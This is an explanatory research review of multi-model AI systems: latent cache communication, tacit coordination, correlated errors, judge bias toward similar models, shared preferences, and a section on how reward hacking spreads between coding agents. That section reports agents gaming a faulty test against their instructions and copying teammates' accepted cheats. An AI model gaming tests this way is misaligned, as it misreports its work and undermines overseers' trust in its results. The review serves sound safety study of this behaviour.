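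Copies of the same model can show the same pattern. In a system that relays caches between copies of Qwen3-8B, Cheng, Das and Ramnath found that blanking the cache lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 14.7 points, while substituting another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The copies could read each other's caches, as the made-up facts showed, but gained almost nothing from the content when both already had the question. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adds another control that replaces the source's message with one the receiving model generates for itself.

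### Sending something the receiving model lacks

If both models have read the question, the source model can still contribute its work on the answer. In Wu and colleagues' own method, the source model drafts an answer and sends the part of its cache that it built while drafting. With Qwen3-8B as the source, the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 78.0% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 37.5% alone and 36.4% when it received the cache from a draft answer to a different question. A source from another model family, Llama, raised its score to 64.7%. When a smaller Qwen source sent only its cache of the question, substituting the cache of a different question made almost no difference.

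The separately trained models do communicate, but much of what the source sends is its answer. Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% alone, close to the combined score. The method also loses much of the speed advantage because the source must write the draft before the receiving model can use it.

Other methods from 2026 let the two models read different texts. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each model part of the evidence needed to answer a question. Their translator compresses both caches into a small shared memory, then retrieves from it a separate update for each position in the receiving model's cache. Across nine ordered pairs of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and five datasets, the method scored 52.4 on average, compared with 48.9 for text exchange, and was 6.8 times faster. The translator was trained on correct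 answers, while the models in the text exchange had no such training, so the 3.5-point lead doesn't show that caches carry more information than text.

A test is more convincing when the receiving model cannot see the question. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with two copies of Qwen3-4B. When both copies could read the school mathematics problems, the receiving copy scored 88.3% with only 10 of the 288 key-value groups in the source's cache, and 91.7% with all of them. When only the source could read the problems, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. This again suggests that a model with the question makes little use of another model's cache.

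Their translator removes the source's position rotations, converts each group separately, and applies the receiving model's rotations. It is first trained to reproduce the cache the receiving model would have computed, then trained on answers. When the receiving model could not see the question, it beat both text exchange and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and Qwen3 pair. It also beat text exchange on three benchmarks when translating from Mistral to Qwen.

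Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, gave the receiving model a translated cache instead of the passage itself. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, average accuracy on questions with fixed options was 95% of the receiving model's accuracy when it read the passage. On questions whose answers had to come from the passage, the score was 121% of the score from reading it. A translation shouldn't contain more information than the passage, so the translator had presumably also learned what a good answer looks like.

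### Fusing caches without training

Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, avoids training by taking a weighted average of the two caches:

θ · source + (1 − θ) · receiving.

Adding one model's cache to another's requires both models to have the same number of layers and key-value heads, and the same head size. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B meet these conditions. In the best case, adding the larger model's cache raised the smaller one's accuracy from 78.0% to 86.6%, slightly above the larger model's own 85.0%. The first token of the answer arrived at most 12.2 times sooner than with text exchange, and in that case the time for the whole answer only fell from 3.9 seconds to 2.6.

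Qwen3-4B scored 83.5% on a science test using only the larger model's cache, but the score fell to 39.2% when the larger model used Qwen3-4B's cache. Matching cache shapes do not explain why the transfer works, because separately trained models normally have different coordinates. The two models may share more of their training history than their sizes suggest.

Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B also have caches of the same shape, but replacing the smaller model's cache with the larger one's reduced the smaller model's accuracy to chance. Mixing in 20% of the larger model's cache still raised the smaller model's science score from 52.7% to 61.1%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the receiving model's cache rather than from the source model's knowledge. Mixing in a cache from an unrelated question would help test this.

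### Choosing the same option without communicating

Copies can also coordinate without exchanging anything. Suppose two models each have to pick one of several options, and both succeed if they pick the same one. If they choose option i with probabilities p_i and q_i, and sample independently, the probability of a match is

Σ p_i q_i.

Two copies of a model with the same prompt and settings have the same probabilities, so if they sample independently, they choose the same answer with probability Σ p_i², where p_i is the probability of answer i. If three possible answers have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the copies match 66% of the time. Copies of another model with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the same answers also match 66% of the time, but the two models match each other only 17% of the time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two models never match each other more often than the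 more self-consistent one matches its own copies.

The copies' advantage depends on their sampling temperature and their prompts. A low temperature makes sampling less random by concentrating probability on the most likely option, so copies match more often. The same weights guarantee the same probabilities only for the same input, so two copies with different instructions or conversation histories may choose differently.

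In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this with focal points, which are options that stand out enough for people to choose them without discussion. They reused 28 questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their score is the number of options times the probability that two randomly chosen players agree, so random choice gives about 1.

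| Players told to coordinate | Amsterdam questions | Nottingham questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.14 |

Each row of models combines several versions from one family. Groups that mixed models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from one family coordinated substantially better. The models within each family aren't exact copies of each other, so the experiment shows an advantage for related models but doesn't measure the full advantage of identical ones.

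When asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option was listed first. Choosing the first option lets two players coordinate only if they see the options in the same order, and the order varied across runs in this experiment. More reasoning did not help. One OpenAI model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option.

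Different models can coordinate well when they share a convention and see the same list. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired different models in a game where both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Eleven of the 12 pairings mostly agreed on the first-listed option, which was also the first player's preference.

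### When copies need to choose differently

Many cooperative tasks require agents to make different choices, such as searching different rooms. Given identical prompts and k options, two copies of a model choose differently with probability 1 − Σ p_i², where p_i is the probability that a copy chooses option i. This probability is at most 1 − 1/k, or 50% for two rooms. Two different models could do better if one happened to tend to choose the first room and the other the second.

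In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that it was playing against a copy of itself. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Copies generally did well in games that reward matching choices, but in games that reward different choices, several smaller models came close to the worst possible outcome because both copies chose the same option.

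GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better. Copies with identical prompts can't beat the equilibrium in these games, so the copies of each model must have used some difference in their prompts, such as which player each one was. A developer can create such a difference by giving each copy a different role.

The games were harder for teams of four to six agents. With three actions to choose from, almost all the models tested scored below the equilibrium in most games. The researchers left the two strongest models out of these tests because of the cost, so the results are weak evidence of what leading models can do.

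### How much it costs to close the gap

The gap in coordination is easy to close. Telling models to choose the way a person from Nottingham would choose raised their score on one question to 4.74 out of a possible 5. A rule such as "choose the first option alphabetically" should work for any models that can follow it, even if their lists are in different orders. If the models can communicate, one short message is enough.

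Sharing caches takes more work. A trained adapter can lose accuracy even when the cache comes from a different version of the same model. Shi, Zheng and Lou restored the accuracy by retraining the adapter, which took about 20 GPU-hours for each new version. Every method they tested did worse with caches from a different pretraining run, with scores falling by up to 0.32. For comparison, having the documents raised scores by 0.29 to 0.47. Translators such as Cache-to-Cache can connect unrelated models, but each one works for one pair in one direction. Connecting ten models to each other would take 90 translators, and updating one model could mean retraining 18 of them.

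Once a translator exists, copies of a model may have little advantage over different models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen averaged 51.2 when it received information from a copy of itself and 51.3 when it received it from Gemma. Gemma averaged 43.2 with a copy and 43.0 with Qwen. All four pairs used a trained translator, so these scores don't measure the main benefit of copies, which is that they can work without one.

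Sharing caches requires access to both models' internals, which rules out most combinations of rival companies' models. Text doesn't require this access, and in the pair of models that Fu and colleagues timed, communicating by text took only about a second longer. Unlike a cache, text also leaves a record that people can read.

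## Shared errors, shared preferences and the spread of behaviour

Copies of a model often choose the same option without communicating, which helps when a task rewards matching choices but does harm when the choice is wrong. If models from different developers also make the same mistakes, people who consult several of them get less protection against error than they expect. Researchers can study these similarities by comparing models' answers alone, so they can include closed models that outsiders can't inspect.

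### Measuring whether two models err alike

Raw agreement, the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, depends heavily on their accuracy. If two models with unrelated errors each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, both will be right on about 81 and both wrong on about one, so they will agree on about 82. If each answers only 50 correctly, they will agree on about 50.

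A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies and c_obs is the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong. If the two models miss the same 6 questions and each misses 4 others, c_obs is 0.92 and k is 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. Unrelated errors would give 0, and missing exactly the same questions would give 1.

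Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, instead measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If the models in the example give the same wrong answer to 4 of the 6 questions they both miss, the rate is 67%. If each question has four options and the models choose at random among the three wrong ones, the expected rate is 33%.

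*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in a measure called CAPA. CAPA uses the same formula as k but counts only identical answers as agreement, so c_obs falls to 0.90. Unrelated models would agree on 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813, of questions, which makes CAPA 0.46. If the models' probabilities are available, CAPA uses the probability that two sampled answers would match.

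Both approaches treat all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. But unrelated models, like people, tend to choose wrong options based on common misconceptions, so two models can agree more often than chance predicts without having much else in common.

### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Chance level |
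|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more than chance would predict. In a regression, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace.

On Helm, accuracy mattered more to agreement than whether the models shared a developer. The regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy raises predicted agreement only from 40% to about 45%. Using CAPA, a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy, Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

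Part of this trend may come from the tests. As models improve, a growing share of the questions that two models both miss have a misleading option or a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. Comparing weak and strong models on a fixed set of questions that all of them miss would help show whether the models themselves are becoming more alike. Models can also reach the same answer through different reasoning, and Usama and Chang reported that models' activations diverge before they answer.

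Some pairs of models look related even though their developers have announced no connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, about 22% of the total. It's hard to see how that could happen without a common origin, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

### Forecasts from three developers

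Forecasting questions mostly avoid faulty answer keys, because later events settle the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The models' errors were correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. The average hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the three models are in effect one oracle with some noise.

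This comparison is doubtful, because both errors subtract the same outcome and so correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. If V_o is the variance of the outcomes and V_p the variance of each model's forecasts, forecasts unrelated to each other or to the outcomes have an error correlation of

V_o / (V_o + V_p).

Suppose half the questions resolve to yes and two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1. The variance of the outcomes, V_o, is then 1/4, the variance of the forecasts, V_p, is 1/12, and the correlation between the forecasters' errors is 0.75, about the same as Spiro's results. Two forecasters who always gave the true probability would have an error correlation of 1. The human figures come from another study, so the same effect may not inflate them as much. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved to yes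 and to no.

The models do share at least one bias. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had passed to people, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the eventual outcome. After controlling for the outcome, Spiro could not distinguish the models' influence from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so some influence remains possible. The forecasters had little reason to copy the models, because their own mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

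Across five topics, people's biases before ChatGPT correlated with the models' biases at 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. That is plausible, but five topics are too few to establish it.

### Panels and judges

Overlapping errors make a panel of models less useful. Suppose a third model with 90% accuracy joins the two in the example, and each pair misses 6 of the 100 questions together. At least two of the three will be wrong on 6 or more questions, compared with about 3 if their errors were independent.

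For averages of numerical estimates, n models whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At Spiro's average of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2, and no number of them is worth more than 1.3. Much of that correlation may come from events that nobody could have predicted, but adding models doesn't average that away either.

Kim and colleagues simulated employers who all used the same job description and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Rejection by every employer can be correct, since 20 perfect judges would all interview the same quarter. But if the models all misjudge an applicant in the same way, applying to more employers won't help.

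Similar problems arise when one model grades another. If both arrive at the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own developer, and underrated more accurate models.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judge models on free-text answers to 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore reduces the bias only to the extent that the judge makes different mistakes from the model it is judging.

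Differences between models' mistakes can also be useful when one model teaches another. Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weaker one's answers in 12 pairs of models, and the stronger model gained more on tasks where the two were less similar. Similarity may make it easier to translate knowledge between models, but it also leaves less for them to learn from each other.

### Do models share preferences?

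Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes and swapped the order of the options to reduce its influence. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the probability of preferring x to y is

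Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that nearly always prefers x to y therefore gets a large difference between the two averages, relative to the variances.

More capable models had more similar utilities, whichever family they came from. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes this. However, weaker models also chose less consistently. Random choices make any two sets of preferences look less alike, so some of the apparent convergence may just be reduced noise.

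In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each possible action represented one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, and the team counted how often each model chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

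Those numbers overstate the difference because the human profiles contain much more noise. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most models answered all 15,000 in five wordings. The average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile. This suggests that the models share broad priorities with people in general, or that some of the suggested actions were better advice.

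Models' averages can also correlate even when the models disagree about individual cases. For example, two models might each choose security 20% of the time but in completely different situations.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found plenty of such disagreement. They wrote over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Among 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, at least one pair disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests. A high count is unsurprising, since 12 models form 66 pairs and the team selected requests partly for disagreement. But most of the models diverged on more than 70,000 requests.

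The differences partly depended on which company made the model. Ethical responsibility more often came first for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok. Models from the same company also disagreed with each other. Together with the results from Huang and colleagues, this suggests that models share general values but resolve conflicts between those values differently.

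### Do stated preferences mean anything?

The way researchers ask a question can change a model's answer. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that models' judgments depend on the order of options and on surface wording. According to *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that scores for cultural alignment varied greatly with format and phrasing. Even in the study by Huang and colleagues, models' answers to a standard values questionnaire correlated with their choices in the dilemmas at only 0.32 on average. If several models respond to a question's wording in the same way, researchers may mistake this for a shared value.

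Zhou and Ackerman (2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*) tested whether models' preferences influence their other behaviour. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

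Promising the model an outcome it had ranked highly did not produce better work than promising one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so extra effort could show up in these tasks.

Models may still have values that affect their actions. Promising to fund something plainly harmful did make their work worse, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. But agreement on forced choices is weak evidence that two models will pursue the same goals.

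### Open-ended answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted the responses into embedding vectors and measured cosine similarity. Responses to the same request from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some models also shared phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case.

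Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if they express different ideas. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, close to the lower end of the range for answers from different models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, a level that the original study treated as evidence of repetition. Pairs of responses from a single model exceeded it about two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after correcting for this resemblance.

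The models often had the same most common idea. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models from three companies compared it to a river in 80.5% of their responses. The share was 90.2% in responses that the original team had collected from 43 models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a matched set of human answers, so the models may be repeating a human cliché about as often as people do, or more often.

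Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for an unusual approach or told the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. Among responses that an AI labeller could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### How cheating spreads between agents

None of the models in these comparisons saw another's answers. When agents work together, they can also become alike by imitation.

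*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

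Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents, 30 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs left it out.

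Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Further experiments planted the cheat, which makes the cause clearer:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so Claude's resistance may depend on the version or the task.

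### Permission or instruction?

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take acceptance as permission, or just because the cheat shows them how to pass the test. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was still there. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, even though the reviewer had rejected it in all but one case. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author or label also raised cheating, from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

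The effect could carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The effect therefore seems to have depended mostly on the text of the conversation, since the model's weights did not change.

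Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

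The planted cheater can't have started all of the cheating. Its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the agents who could choose, but 11% of those agents cheated in the first round after its cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have led agents to cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none who saw an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

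Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment where agents saw a warning, 82% cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

### Conventions

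A convention is a habit that members of a group follow because they see others following it. Vaid cites work by De Marzo and colleagues (2026) on language models conforming to a group, and interprets the accepted cheat as a sign of what the team tolerates. In this view, the same model with the same instructions can follow opposite conventions, depending on what is in the record.

Models can coordinate without communicating by choosing a focal point. This choice comes from a tendency they already share, so separate groups should tend to choose the same one. A convention can instead depend on what somebody in the group happened to do first. Testing an agent alone can miss a convention, because the agent has no group to imitate.

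### Origin, data and contact

Models in a population can be alike because they have a common origin, shared training data, or past contact with each other. They may also agree because the evidence supports the same answer, in which case nothing needs fixing.

| Cause of likeness | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Common origin | Related models agree more than equally accurate unrelated ones | Use models with different base models |
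| Common data | Unrelated models that have never interacted share an error found in their training data | Use different data, or check answers against outside evidence |
| Contact | Agreement rises after models read each other's work | Collect answers separately and control what the models share |

A panel of models may contain several versions of one base model under different names. Statistical tests can reveal this when the weights are public. For closed models, a near-perfect match in wrong answers is a warning sign. Replacing related models should help, but on Helm, having the same developer had only a small effect, which suggests that most shared errors would remain.

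Shared data is harder to avoid, because developers use much of the same public text and may also train on each other's outputs, which can pass on traits as well as facts. No experiment described here isolates the effect of shared data by training otherwise identical models on different data. Jiang and colleagues do not establish whether similar answers come from pretraining, later training or copied outputs. Where retraining is impossible, the best protection is a check that doesn't rely on what the models have learned, such as running a program on hidden tests or asking a person with direct knowledge.

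Using models from different developers only partly prevents behaviour from spreading through contact, since models can copy each other through ordinary text. Having them answer before they see each other's work makes more sense. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before acceptance. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this. However, keeping models apart does not correct errors they already share.

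Developers can also choose panels by measured differences instead of company names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this with a file-compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of one model's answer and C(xy) that of two models' answers joined together, their distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

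If two answers each compress to 100 bytes and compress together to 150 bytes, the distance between them is 0.5. The more structure the answers share, the smaller the joint file and the distance. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes in each answer and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could predict, so that the result would depend on the order of the text.

They measured these distances on open-ended answers from 38 models, then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. More distant pairs shared fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22). The chance-corrected score for shared failure was 0.167 for the closest fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the most distant fifth. The correction treats a wrong answer as partly expected when most other models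 also give it, so the score can understate mistakes that nearly every model makes. A panel of more distant models would probably share fewer errors, but it would still need an outside check.
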